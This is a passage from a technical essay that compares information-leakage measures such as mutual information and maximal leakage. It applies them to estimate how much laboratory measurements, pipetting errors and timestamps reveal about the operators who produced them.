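A designer may not be able to list everything that someone could try to infer. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure for this situation, called *maximal leakage*. The observer wants to guess some unknown quantity U, such as the operator's handedness, which may be related to X partly by chance. The definition considers every possible U that affects the record only through X, and takes the one for which the record improves a guess the most:

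Maximal leakage = max over U of log₂( V(U|Y) / V(U) )

Issa and colleagues prove that this measure equals log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x), where the maximum covers every x that could occur, so it can be computed even though the number of possible targets is unlimited. It equals the min-capacity provided that every operator in the channel does at least some runs. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi had already derived the same quantity in *Quantitative notions of leakage for one-try attacks*, by instead fixing the target as X and taking the worst prior.

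A record that seems useless for guessing one secret can still help an observer guess another. Suppose that, in the laboratory where one early starter does half of the runs, this operator divides their runs evenly among 15 projects, while each of the others works on a single project of their own. There are now 30 equally common projects. If the start time depends on the operator but not on the project, seeing it raises the chance of guessing the project from 3.3% to 6%, a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The same start time leaked zero bits about the operator by min-entropy leakage. Issa and colleagues construct the worst case in their proof in the same way, by dividing the common secret into equally likely pieces, which removes the advantage that the observer had from the prior.

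They also show that maximal leakage stays the same if the observer may choose the target after seeing the record, make several guesses or use any non-negative gain function. Allowing approximate guesses cannot increase it. Maximal leakage limits the absolute rise in the chance of a correct guess as well as the ratio. If it is ℓ bits, the chance can rise by at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ). For Log B, that limit is 50 percentage points, which is exactly what an observer trying to guess the shift gains.

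The condition that U affects the record only through X is easy to overlook. Handedness usually satisfies it in the example laboratory, but lack of sleep, which varies from run to run, does not. To cover lack of sleep, the designer could define X as the operator and their state that day, or define X as the time someone pressed Start and Y as the time the log records. Either choice requires a new channel, whose min-capacity may be higher.

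Maximal leakage can also be too conservative to be useful. Suppose that a secret and a recorded measurement both vary continuously, follow a joint bell-curve distribution and have a correlation of 0.1. Their mutual information is only 0.007 bits, but Issa and colleagues show that the maximal leakage is infinite for any correlation other than zero. The worst case includes targets that depend on extremely rare values of the secret. Maximal leakage is finite when the secret is one of 16 operators, where the limit is 4 bits, or when the log has a fixed number of possible entries.

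### What mutual information is still good for

Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) found in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that Smith's objection matters in practice. They studied a different kind of record, the time a computer takes to decrypt a message, and how much it reveals about the secret key after random delays are added to disguise that time. In a model with 1,024-bit keys and in timings from a real processor with 16-bit keys, mutual information and capacity both understated how much the timings improved a guess at the key. Maximal leakage gave the improvement exactly, as it must when every key is equally likely and each key produces a fixed time before the delay is added.

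The choice of measure also affected which protection looked best. In a small example with four possible values, Wu and colleagues give the best disguise under each measure for the same average cost. The disguise that minimises mutual information scatters each value at random over the higher ones, while the one that minimises maximal leakage mostly merges the values into two groups. Calculating both measures from their published probabilities gives:

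| | Random scattering | Merging into groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.84 bits | 1.04 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 1.39 bits | 1.17 bits |

A designer who looked only at mutual information would choose scattering, and some observers would be able to guess better as a result.

These are good reasons not to use mutual information as a ceiling, but unlike the other measures, it reflects any change in the observer's probabilities, even one that doesn't change the best guess. That is why the mutual information for the start time was 0.43 bits in the laboratory with one very busy operator.

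It also adds up in a convenient way. The information from two fields is the information from the first plus whatever the second adds:

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁)

If the fields are unrelated once we know the operator, their joint mutual information is never more than the sum of their separate amounts. Min-entropy leakage can exceed that sum. In the laboratory with the busy operator, suppose that a second field separates early from late starters as well as the start time does, and that the two fields are otherwise unrelated. Each field alone leaks zero bits by this measure, but together they leak 0.06 bits, because the observer changes their guess when both point to a late starter. An analyst who checked the fields one at a time would miss this leak. For such fields, joint min-capacity, like mutual information, never exceeds the sum of the separate amounts, which becomes important with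 thousands of records.

Alvim and colleagues show that mutual information is a form of additive leakage in which the observer states a probability for every possible secret and scores the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The observer does best by stating honest probabilities, and mutual information is the average improvement in the score after seeing the record. Developers train most classifiers and language models to improve the same score, usually called log-loss. The 5.6 bits about authors in Blevins and Quigley's molecules came from comparing such scores. For an AI that learns by predicting, mutual information is the most that a record could improve its average score, provided the AI starts with the prior used to calculate the mutual information.

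*Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) cites uses of maximal leakage in learning theory, where it helps limit how much worse an algorithm does on new data than on its training data. The paper also describes a family of measures with mutual information at one end and maximal leakage at the other. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024) define a broader class of measures, including maximal leakage, that score an observer by the probability of correctly guessing an unknown target. Some privacy work still uses mutual information. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) does so because of its link to rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits are needed to reproduce data to a given accuracy.

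### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much could the record improve average predictions about the operator? | Mutual information | 1.05 bits | 1 bit |
| By what factor does it improve a single guess at the name? | Min-entropy leakage | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| By what factor does it improve a specified task, such as naming the shift? | g-leakage | 0.55 bits | 1 bit |
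| How many more guesses at the name in every 100 would be right? | Additive leakage | 44 | 6 |
| How much could a cooperative sender reliably transmit per record? | Capacity | 1.05 bits | 1 bit |
| What is the largest factor for any prior and any target that depends on the operator? | Min-capacity, or maximal leakage | 3 bits | 1 bit |

A designer who wants an upper limit on what an unknown observer could gain needs the measure in the last row, while someone estimating what a model will learn on average needs the one in the first. A figure of "1 bit" is ambiguous unless the measure is named. A log that shows the operator's name on a quarter of runs and is blank on the rest has a mutual information of 1 bit, but a log that shows the name on only one run in 15 has a min-capacity of 1 bit.

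## Bits carried by measurement errors and variation

If an operator always pipettes slightly too much, the error gives an observer a clue to who did the work. Researchers who study such errors usually want to eliminate them, so they report how much of the variation in their measurements is associated with the operator. A short calculation converts that share into bits.

### From a share of variance to bits

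Variance is the average squared distance of measurements from their mean. Suppose each measurement Y is the sum of a general mean μ, the operator's effect A (how far that person's results tend to lie above or below the mean) and everything else, E:

Y = μ + A + E

If A and E are unrelated, their variances add up, and the operator's share of the total is:

r = var(A) / (var(A) + var(E))

Now suppose that A and E both follow normal distributions, or bell curves. A normal distribution with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v), so a wider curve means more uncertainty. Before learning the operator's effect, an observer faces the full variance of Y. Afterwards only var(E) remains, which is a fraction 1 − r of the total. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

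I(A;Y) = ½ log₂(2πe var(Y)) − ½ log₂(2πe (1 − r) var(Y)) = −½ log₂(1 − r)

Mutual information is symmetric, so one measurement also reveals this much about the operator's effect. The amount is 0.037 bits if operators account for 5% of the variance, 0.5 bits if they account for 50%, and 1 bit if they account for 75%. Operators would have to account for 52% of the variance to match the 0.53 bits from the start time in the example laboratory.

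The formula measures information about the operator's effect, whereas a designer may care about the operator's identity. Two people with the same average result have the same effect, so this method can't distinguish them. A laboratory with 16 people has only 16 effects, which can't form a true normal distribution. The formula then gives an upper limit, because information theory shows that, for a given variance, a normally distributed signal carries the most information through normal noise. If each person's results scatter normally and equally widely around their own average, differences in those averages can reveal at most −½ log₂(1 − r) bits per measurement about who did the work.

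This limit applies to mutual information, not to the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose the difference between two equally likely operators accounts for 5% of the variance. An observer who knows both averages would name the right operator 59% of the time instead of 50%. That is 0.24 bits of min-entropy leakage, more than six times the 0.037 bits from the formula. An observer who doesn't know the averages and has no labelled records to learn them from would do worse.

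### Twelve experimenters in three laboratories

The best-designed estimates of r come from research on mice, where scientists have worried for years that results depend on who handles the animals. von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, ran the same experiment in Bern, Münster and Osnabrück. In each laboratory, four people tested two strains of mice, with 12 animals per strain planned for each person. The team deliberately chose both novices and experienced handlers, and two of the three laboratories used both men and women.

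The tests took eight days and included mazes, an open arena, a new cage and a nest-building task. The researchers also tracked weight and a stress hormone. From 20 outcomes, they chose ten that were not strongly correlated with one another, then estimated how much of the variance in each was explained by the strain, laboratory, experimenter, cage and other factors.

The experimenter accounted for a median of 5% of the variance, which converts to 0.037 bits per measurement. That is under 1% of the 4 bits needed to identify an operator in the example laboratory. The experimenter's share ranged from zero to 27%, or 0.23 bits, across the ten outcomes. The laboratory accounted for more of the variance than the experimenter in nine of the ten, with a median share of 25%.

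These estimates are very uncertain, mainly because the sample includes only 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for the highest share runs from 2% to 97%, or 0.015 to 2.5 bits. The upper end is not a useful limit, since identifying one of the four people in a known laboratory takes only 2 bits. Even for the outcome with an estimated share of zero, the interval reaches 13%, or 0.10 bits.

The experimenters also worked one after another, each with a separate delivery of mice. The 5% therefore includes the effects of anything that changed between deliveries, such as noise or temperature, and probably overstates the effect of people's handling and habits. If each person kept to their own batch, an observer could identify them just as well from a quirk of the batch, but this would no longer work once people shared batches.

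However, 5% may be too low for this purpose, because it is a share of all the variance, including differences between strains and between laboratories. A science AI would need to know the strain and would probably know the laboratory, so it could subtract both before looking for the experimenter. The variation that von Kortzfleisch and colleagues could not attribute to any source had a median share of 47%. If we treat the two medians as if they came from one outcome, the experimenter's share of what is left is about 10%, or 0.07 bits.

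### The mouse archive that ranked people above genes

An older result looks much more alarming. Chesler, Wilson and colleagues (2002), in *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors*, analysed one group's records of 8,034 mice and found that the experimenter affected results on a tail-withdrawal test more than the animal's genotype did. The experimenter lets a mouse crawl into a small cloth and cardboard pocket, dips its tail into water at 49°C, and uses a handheld stopwatch to time how long the mouse takes to pull its tail away.

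A regression tree ranked the influences by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever factor best separated quick responses from slow ones. The experimenter came first with a score of 100, followed by genotype with 78 and season with 36. The top factor gets 100 by convention, so these scores only rank the factors and can't go into the formula.

Chesler's doctoral dissertation, which describes the archive in full, gives the averages behind the ranking for the five experimenters who did 95% of the tests. Their average times ranged from 2.3 to 3.6 seconds, and the standard deviation of all the times was 1.3 seconds. Differences between the five averages account for roughly 16% of the variance, so each mouse's time carries roughly 0.13 bits about who tested it. Although 11 people contributed to the archive, the experimenter's identity contained only 2.1 bits of information, because two of them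 did three quarters of the tests.

Even the 16% may not be due to the experimenters, since some of them tested strains that others never did. Chesler warns that many factors in the archive are confounded in this way, so the group ran a balanced experiment. On one day in May 2001, the two busiest experimenters tested 192 mice from three strains, with every combination of strain, sex, time of day, order of testing and experimenter equally represented. The experimenter accounted for 34% of the variation and the strain for 27%. Mice took an average of 3.4 seconds to respond with one experimenter and 2.1 seconds with the other.

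A share of 34% gives at most 0.30 bits to an observer who sees only the response time. If the observer also knows the strain, sex, time and order, the remaining scatter is only about 0.6 seconds. The difference between the testers then makes up 56% of the variance, and the limit rises to 0.60 bits. With just two testers, the exact figure is 0.57 bits from one mouse, out of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart.

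Nobody identified the cause of these differences. *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior* (Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere, 2002), a shorter report on the same work, found no correlation between the experimenters' results and their age, sex or experience. The researchers suspected differences in handling. The stopwatch would also have added each person's reaction time. The differences persisted even though the head of the laboratory or a student he had trained taught everyone the test, and each person's data counted only once their results were consistent and within the range of earlier ones.

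*Normative Preclinical Algesiometry Data* (Zumbusch, McEachern and colleagues, 2024) describes a later and larger archive from the same line of research. It contains 97,332 measurements of how 8,150 mice reacted to pressure or heat on a hind paw, about 12 per mouse, all collected in one laboratory over 20 years. The paper reports effects of the tester and the tester's sex, along with the mouse's genotype and sex. An archive this large could have revealed even a tiny shift caused by a tester, so its size makes it more believable that testers matter but doesn't make r any larger.

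### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 5% and 34% comes from differences in what the experimenter had to do. In the tail test, a person restrains the animal, applies the stimulus and works the stopwatch, so they can directly affect the measurement. Experimenters have much less influence on a mouse's weight or the nest it builds overnight. von Kortzfleisch and colleagues suggest that experimenters might matter more in studies with a lot of handling.

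The shares also have different denominators. The balanced tail test used one laboratory on one day, with mice of nearly the same age and weight, which removed many other sources of variation. The same two people would have had a smaller share in a dataset from three laboratories. So r depends on the dataset as well as the people in it, and a designer can't use another laboratory's figure without checking what else varied there.

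The two testers already had quite different averages in the archive, at 3.6 and 2.6 seconds, so their 34% is a poor guide to how much two randomly chosen colleagues would differ. Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher, co-wrote both the 2002 and 2024 analyses. The evidence for large experimenter effects is real, but here it comes mostly from one research group and one kind of test.

Other studies find smaller effects. In *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies* (Nigri, Åhlgren and colleagues, 2022), a 25-year-old woman and a 49-year-old man each tested mice in both Zurich and Helsinki, which separates the person's effect from the place's. Across 526 measures, the study estimated that the experimenter's influence on agreement between experiments was 5–10%, compared with 70% for the strain. These percentages aren't quite the r in the formula, so they can't be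 used in it directly. The experimenter affected measures of anxiety and activity more than measures of coordination.

The operator's trace seems fainter in experiments on cells in chips, since cells can't be frightened by the person handling them. *Optimal experimental design for efficient toxicity testing in microphysiological systems* (Cairns, Leonard and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments on human bone marrow cells grown in small chips with circulating fluid. Operator effects often came close to statistical significance without reaching it, while the incubator clearly affected some types of cell. In one experiment, each operator had a separate incubator, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. In the other two, they assigned different operators to the two halves of each incubator.

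The table converts the mouse results. The last column assumes two equally likely people whose averages differ by enough to produce the share shown.

| Measurement | Experimenter's share | Limit per measurement | Correct guesses between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median outcome, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues | 5% | 0.037 bits | 59% |
| Tail-test archive, from averages in Chesler | 16% | 0.13 bits | 67% |
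| Highest outcome, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues | 27% | 0.23 bits | 73% |
| Balanced tail test, response time only | 34% | 0.30 bits | 76% |
| Balanced tail test, other conditions known | 56% | 0.60 bits | 87% |

### The experimenter's sex

An observer can exploit a personal quirk only if they know whose it is. But even someone who has never heard of the laboratory could infer traits that affect measurements the same way everywhere.

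The experimenter's sex appears to be one of the bits carried by variation in measurements. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* reported in 2014 that Mogil's group injected mice and rats in the ankle and scored the pain in their faces. The animals showed about 40% less pain when a man stayed in the room than when a woman did. A T-shirt that a man had worn the night before had the same effect, and so did chemicals from the armpit. The animals had raised levels of a stress hormone, and the stress suppressed their response to pain. Collaborators in Sweden repeated some of the experiments with the same results.

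The group then reanalyzed its old data, including results from hot-water tests, and found that mice tested by men had been less sensitive to pain. The records had therefore contained information about the experimenter's sex for years. This seems to conflict with the 2002 finding that sex did not correlate with the differences between experimenters. But the archive behind that finding covered only 11 experimenters, two of whom did most of the work, so a comparison of men and women could easily have missed a real effect.

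To calculate how many bits one measurement carries about the experimenter's sex, we would need to know how widely individual animals vary, as well as the 40% difference in averages. Male guinea pigs, cats and dogs caused the same stress, so a low pain score is evidence of a male mammal near the cage, but not necessarily a male experimenter. A woman's presence also seemed to counteract a man's, so the score might not reveal a man who worked alongside a woman. The effect fades with time, and McGill University, where Mogil works, quotes his advice that a man should sit with the animals for a while before testing them. Following this advice would improve a laboratory's science and also reduce the leak.

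Williams reports in *Sex of Researcher Influences Ketamine's Effects in Mice* that Todd Gould's laboratory at the University of Maryland couldn't replicate its own tests of ketamine as an antidepressant. How long the mice swam in a tank depended on which lab member ran the experiment.

### Nineteen people with pipettes

Most laboratory work doesn't involve animals, and the operator mainly affects how much liquid goes into the tube. Stavarache, Nicolescu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect directly in *A Real-Life Reproducibility Assessment for NMR Metabolomics* by asking 19 people, from undergraduates to experienced researchers, to pipette distilled water and weigh it. Each person did this 240 times, for a total of 4,560 pipettings. They pipetted each of two volumes 60 times with a new plastic tip for every transfer, and 60 times using the same tip for ten transfers in a row.

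Stavarache and colleagues *centred* each set of 60 weights by expressing every weight as a percentage of the set's average. Centring removes any constant error. Someone who always delivered 2% too little would average 100% after centring, the same as someone who was always right. The centred data therefore has an r of zero and, by the formula, carries no information about the operator.

The scatter in a person's results does reveal something about them, because some people were more consistent than others. Excluding occasional accidents, eight of the 19 had a variability below 2%, seven were between 2% and 3%, and three were at 4% or more. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that everyone's results scatter equally.

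Differences in spread alone can leak more than differences in averages. If two equally likely operators produce normally distributed results with the same average, but one has twice the other's standard deviation, a single measurement carries 0.13 bits about who made it, and an observer would guess correctly 66% of the time. A result far from the average points to the more variable operator, and a result near it points, more weakly, to the other. This leak is more than three times the 0.037 bits from the median outcome in the mouse study, and centring does not reduce it.

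Centring also doesn't remove accidents. Stavarache and colleagues counted 76 pipettings with deviations over 10%, which appears to mean more than 5% above or below the average. They attribute these to lapses of attention and disturbances such as someone opening a door. One pipetting in 60 was an accident, so whether an accident happened has an entropy of 0.12 bits and can reveal at most that much, on average, about who was pipetting.

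But a single accident can reveal far more than the average, as can the occasional label that contains a full name. If one person had caused all 76 accidents, the accident flag would have leaked only 0.07 bits per pipetting on average, but each accident would have identified that person with certainty, revealing 4.2 bits among 19 people. Repeating a failed transfer also leaves a second clue in the timestamps.

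The experiment can't show how much of the difference in spread is due to people. Each operator used one balance and one pair of pipettes throughout, so the effect of an unsteady hand can't be distinguished from that of a worn pipette. The balances are unlikely to be the main cause, since they were repeatable to 0.2 milligrams and even the smaller volume of water weighed about 100 milligrams. The pipettes are a more serious concern because the researchers used them without checking their calibration. There were only eight pipettes for 19 people, so several operators must have shared a pair. Comparing those operators with one another would begin to separate the operators' effect from the pipettes'.

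Errors caused by a worn pipette are as good a clue to who took a measurement as errors caused by a shaky hand, as long as the same person keeps using that pipette. The difference matters when designing a lab process to prevent identification, because rotating pipettes between people would break the link to the person, but errors from a shaky hand would continue with any pipette.

### Correcting real data for the operator

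Stavarache and colleagues then tested whether these errors remain in a finished analysis. Several operators prepared samples from a single pool of urine, and two machines in different towns measured the substances in it by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how they respond to a magnetic field. All 389 measurements should have been the same.

Measured amounts of creatinine, a natural waste product, showed faint patterns. Most came from a recalibration of one machine and disappeared when the researchers compared each result only with others from the same machine and day. The remaining pattern was specific to one operator and disappeared only when the researchers also compared each operator's results with that operator's average. This correction requires the operators' names, so a designer using it would have to apply it before deleting them.

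The correction did little to reduce large errors. Operators had also pipetted a reference substance into each sample, and 95.1% of its measurements fell within a 10% band. Adjusting for each operator's average raised this to 96.1%. Most of the outliers were single mistakes, which an operator's average can't predict.

Reporting the ratio of two substances that occur naturally in urine, such as citrate and creatinine, worked much better. Someone who pipettes 5% too much urine adds 5% too much of each, so the error cancels when one is divided by the other. All 389 citrate and creatinine ratios fell within a 4% band. By contrast, 7.7% of the ratios of creatinine to the reference substance, which operators add separately, fell outside a band more than twice as wide. Releasing only ratios between natural substances would remove most of the pipetting trace without anyone having to know who the operators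 were, though the AI would lose the absolute concentrations.

### What automation removes and what it leaves

A liquid-dispensing robot removes the errors caused by unsteady hands and by lapses of attention partway through a plate. Replacing a stopwatch with a sensor removes the variation caused by the experimenter's reaction time. People still affect the measurements through the work they do before and around them, such as making up stock solutions, calibrating machines and looking after cells or animals.

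Less noise from the machine can make these remaining traces easier to see, because r measures the person's effect relative to everything else. Suppose the concentration of a stock solution varies consistently with who makes it, with a standard deviation of 1% between makers. If a person pipettes the solution by hand with a scatter of 3%, the maker's share of the variance is 10%, and one measurement carries 0.08 bits about the maker's effect. If a robot dispenses it with a scatter of 1%, the trace of the person who pipettes disappears, but the maker's share rises to 50% and one measurement carries 0.5 bits about the maker's effect, more than six times as much.

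People aren't perfectly consistent from one batch to the next. Averaging all the wells on a plate would cancel most of the robot's scatter but none of the variation between one maker's batches, which would limit how well an observer could recognise the maker. Centring each batch would remove the maker's constant error, but also any real difference between batches that the AI needed to detect.

Laboratories can still produce different results when measurement is automated. Nigri and colleagues cite studies in which machines monitored mice in their home cages without an experimenter present. The results were more reproducible than those from conventional tests, but the mice's behaviour still differed detectably between laboratories.

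## Bits carried by timestamps and the pace of work

Even when a robot does the pipetting, the log records when someone pressed Start. Start times depend on when people's shifts begin, whether they work at weekends and when they stop for lunch. The gaps between steps also depend on people, since an operator may pause to think, answer the phone or wait for a colleague. A machine working through a fixed list usually leaves gaps of similar length.

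If a log rounds each start time to the hour, a week has 168 possible entries, so one entry can carry at most 7.4 bits (log₂ 168). In principle, that is more than enough to identify one of 16 operators, but it would do so reliably only if no two operators ever started in the same hour of the week, and real schedules overlap.

### Three years of one microscope

The microscope archive that Kalinin and colleagues reconstructed is the most detailed published record of laboratory timing for estimating what timestamps reveal about people. It covers 2023 to 2026 and comes from a scanning probe microscope, which examines a surface with a fine tip. The archive contains 32,677 images and 85,619 spectroscopy measurements, for a total of 118,296 timestamped events. Most of the spectroscopy measurements take seconds and record how the surface responds at one point. The saved images and measurements took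 about 1,828 hours to acquire.

Of this time, 50.8% fell outside 08:00–18:00 and 21.5% fell at weekends. If the microscope had run evenly around the clock, the figures would have been 58.3% and 28.6%, so the working week had only a small effect on when it ran. Knowing whether an hour of acquisition fell between 08:00 and 18:00 gives an observer about 0.004 bits of information about whether it came from this microscope or from one that never stops, assuming the two are equally likely.

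On its busiest day, the microscope acquired data for 23.5 hours, presumably unattended for most of that time. Its files do not show whether a person, a script or an AI agent was in control. A measurement at three in the morning may only mean that someone set up a long run before going home.

The weekly pattern also changed over time. Kalinin and colleagues compared months by the share of acquisition in each of the 168 hours of the week. Some months had relatively more acquisition from Thursday to Saturday, and others had more on Sunday and early in the week. Months also differed in how acquisition was split between weekday daytime and nights and weekends. These two patterns explained only 22% of the variation between months, and either could reflect a new type of experiment as easily as a new person.

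### Telling people from machines by their pace

Since the files did not record who was in control, Kalinin and colleagues inferred it mainly from the gaps between measurements. They reasoned that automated routines keep a regular rhythm, while people pause for varying lengths of time to inspect an image or change a setting. Their rule has four steps:

1. Sort the gaps between consecutive measurements into bins that each span a 10% range, so that gaps of 60 and 64 seconds might share a bin.
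2. Look at a window of 11 measurements. If at least 60% of the gaps fall into the two fullest bins, the pace counts as a machine's. The rule allows two bins because some routines alternate between a quick measurement and a slow one.
3. Treat an unbroken stretch of at least 25 such measurements as an automated batch.
4. Classify a session of at least ten measurements as automated if batches contain at least half of them and the operator's settings changed in no more than 40% of the steps. Every other session counts as manual.

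The manual sessions contained 39,704 measurements, about a third of the archive. If that share is right, learning whether a person paced a given measurement provides 0.92 bits of information on average. The rule calculates its labels from timing and settings, so these reveal the labels completely. How accurate the labels are is unknown, because there is no record of who was in control. The rule could label a patient person repeating one measurement as a machine, and it might label an AI agent that stops for varying lengths of time to analyse images as a person.

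### Eight kinds of decision

Within the 604 manual sessions, Kalinin and colleagues labelled each measurement by how it differed from the one before.

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Survey | The session's first image |
| Zoom out | An image more than 25% wider than the last |
| Zoom in | An image less than 80% as wide as the last |
| Repeat | The same image again with the same settings |
| Retry | The same image again with different settings |
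| Relocate | A move of more than half the image's width |
| Point | Spectroscopy outside a machine-paced batch |
| Grid | Spectroscopy inside a machine-paced batch |

After zooming out, operators zoomed back in 67% of the time, so they moved back and forth around a feature rather than steadily towards it. After relocating, they took a spectroscopy measurement 90% of the time, so they rarely moved just to look around.

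Retries made up 18.8% of the measurements but 31.8% of the acquiring time, more than any other state. The shares differ because an image takes minutes (a typical survey took 256 seconds), while a typical point measurement took six seconds. A third of retries were followed immediately by a relocation, which Kalinin and colleagues interpret as an operator trying a few settings, failing to fix the image and abandoning the spot.

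Whether a measurement is a retry has an entropy of 0.70 bits, so this fact alone can reveal at most 0.70 bits about who was working. The actual amount is probably far smaller. If two operators were equally likely to be working, and 13% of one operator's measurements were retries compared with 25% of the other's, each measurement would carry 0.017 bits about which of them was working, though this can add up over many runs. Kalinin and colleagues pooled all the operators, so the real differences between them are unknown.

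Even when pooled, the retries contain information about people in general. Each one reflects someone's judgement that an image was not good enough, and the settings show what they tried next. Kalinin and colleagues propose using the rejected image, the correction and the eventual outcome to train AI agents. A restricted science AI given the same data would learn about human judgement.

The pace of work can change even when the operator doesn't. The laboratory studied different materials in blocks lasting weeks or months, and only about 20% of the records could be matched to a material. More retries in March might therefore be due to a difficult sample. But if each material belonged to one person's project, the sample's effect on the timing would help identify that person.

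Saved files also omit much of what operators do. In a typical session, recorded acquisition filled 47% of the time. The rest included adjusting the instrument, moving around the sample, transferring data, recovering from faults and thinking. The files don't show which of these the operator was doing.

Kalinin and colleagues propose that future instruments log failures, the operator's identity, login and logout times, and what controlled each action, such as a person, a fixed script or an AI agent. The log would also distinguish human reasoning from waiting and from an agent's reasoning. They hope that records of failures will give warning of breakdowns, and they want to use operators' histories to train people, not to rank them. But the controller label alone would reveal the full 0.92 bits, where the timing rule allows only a guess. The log would also measure hesitation and record it in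 its own field.

### National habits in submission times

Timestamps can also reflect the customs of the country where someone works. In *Working 9 to 5, not the way to make an academic living*, Barnett, Mewburn and Schroter (2019) analysed when researchers submitted 49,464 manuscripts and 76,678 peer reviews to the medical journals *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open* between 2012 and 2019. They used the researchers' addresses to convert the submission system's times to local time.

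On average, researchers submitted 14% of manuscripts and 18% of reviews at weekends, with little change over the seven years but consistent differences between countries. Researchers in China submitted 22–23% of their work at weekends, compared with 10–17% in Scandinavian countries, depending on the journal and type of submission. Manuscripts from China were 86% more common than average in the hour after midnight, and manuscripts from Denmark were 57% more common than average in the middle of the day.

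These effects are large by the standards of social science but small in bits. If a submission is equally likely to come from either of two countries, one with a weekend share of 23% and the other with 10%, learning whether it arrived on a weekend gives 0.023 bits about which country it came from. A rarer observation can be more informative. If a manuscript is equally likely to have come from China or from a country with the average pattern, a submission time just after midnight raises the probability that it came from China to 65%.

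Barnett and colleagues had no names, ages or sexes, so they couldn't compare individuals within a country. A submission time records only the final click, and the author may have done the writing in office hours or been travelling. For a cloud laboratory with clients around the world, the conversion to local time matters more than any of these habits. In an unconverted log, the hours when a client never sends anything would roughly show their time zone.

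### Burnout in clinical activity logs

Hospitals have studied whether logs reveal how people are coping, which in a laboratory would be information about an operator's temporary state. Patient-record software logs each time a physician opens a file, writes a note or orders a test. In *Predicting physician burnout using clinical activity logs*, Lou and colleagues (2022) collected records of more than 10 million such actions by 88 trainee physicians, who also completed monthly burnout surveys.

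Models that used measures of workload to identify burned-out physicians barely beat chance. Their AUROC was 0.595, meaning that 59.5% of the time a model would give a burned-out physician a higher risk score than one who wasn't burned out. The 95% confidence interval, 0.355 to 0.808, included the 0.5 expected from guessing. Models using the timing of the work did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.581.

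The workload models classified 56.7% of cases correctly. To convert this to bits, suppose that half of the cases are burnout and that the model is equally accurate for both groups. The uncertainty before seeing the model's answer is then 1 bit. Afterwards, the answer is right with probability 0.567, so the remaining uncertainty is:

0.567 log₂(1/0.567) + 0.433 log₂(1/0.433) = 0.987 bits

The model's answer therefore provides 1 − 0.987 = 0.013 bits. That is very little for a month in which each physician generated an average of 25,691 logged actions. The figure measures only what these models extracted. It is also uncertain, because the upper end of the confidence interval for accuracy was 74.2%, which would provide 0.18 bits.

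Adding each physician's burnout score from the start of the study raised the accuracy to 78.1%, or 0.24 bits by the same conversion. But that score alone did about as well, so an observer who already knew it would have learned almost nothing more from the logs.

A more sophisticated model extracted somewhat more information. In *HiPAL*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2022) gave a neural network the sequence of actions and the time between them, using over 15 million log entries from what appear to be the same 88 trainees. They tested it only on physicians whose logs were not in the training data. The best version had an AUROC of 0.648 and an accuracy of 64%. That accuracy corresponds to about 0.06 bits if burnout and its absence were equally common. If they weren't, some of the accuracy could come from favouring the more common answer.

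Timing contributed modestly to the model's performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the time gaps between actions from one version of the model, its AUROC fell from 0.635 to 0.617. Removing the daily-rhythm features had almost the same effect. Scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between repeated tests, so either drop could be mostly noise.

Tawfik and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Primary Care Physician Burnout From Electronic Health Record Use Measures*, studied 233 experienced physicians at 60 clinics. Their main model was poor at identifying individuals with burnout, with an AUROC of 0.59 (interval 0.48 to 0.77). Averages for whole clinics were more informative, correctly classifying 56% of clinics in the quarter with the most burnout and 85% of the others.

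| Secret | Entropy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Is this physician burned out? | 0.86 bits | about 0.015 bits |
| Is this clinic in the worst quarter? | 0.81 bits | 0.11 bits |

The figure for physicians assumes that the model's risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the figure for clinics comes from a small sample, so the sevenfold difference is only rough. In *A Peek Inside Doctors' Notes Reveals Symptoms of Burnout* (Waikar, 2024), Tawfik says there was "only a limited signal" for individuals. Averaging across a clinic's physicians presumably helps because it cancels many individual differences and leaves the conditions that colleagues share. The predictors also went well beyond timing, including the physician's age and how much of the notes other staff wrote.

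A laboratory's logs might likewise say more about whether its staff are overworked than about which of them is struggling.

### Recognising a person by their timing

Identity is much easier to extract than burnout, at least from other kinds of timing data. In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) studied 1,972 iPhone users whose phones recorded when they opened certain apps, mostly social media. They split each person's record into an earlier and a later half, and calculated how activity in each half was spread over 45-minute slots. They tried to match the halves by similarity, without using app names.

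| Group | People | Correct first match | Leakage, at least | Bits needed to identify someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish adolescents | 243 | 18.5% | 5.5 bits | 7.9 |
| Young people in Germany | 262 | 13.7% | 5.2 bits | 8.0 |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 8.3% | 6.9 bits | 10.5 |

Leakage here means min-entropy leakage, calculated from the improvement over a blind guess. Each half contained hundreds of events on average, so the bits come from weeks or months of behaviour rather than a single record. Adding the apps' names and the order in which people used them raised the success rates to 22%, 22% and 15%. For the Danish group, then, timing alone provided most of the identifying information. One institution had decided that the German study needed no formal ethics vote, partly because it considered the data unsuitable for identifying individuals.

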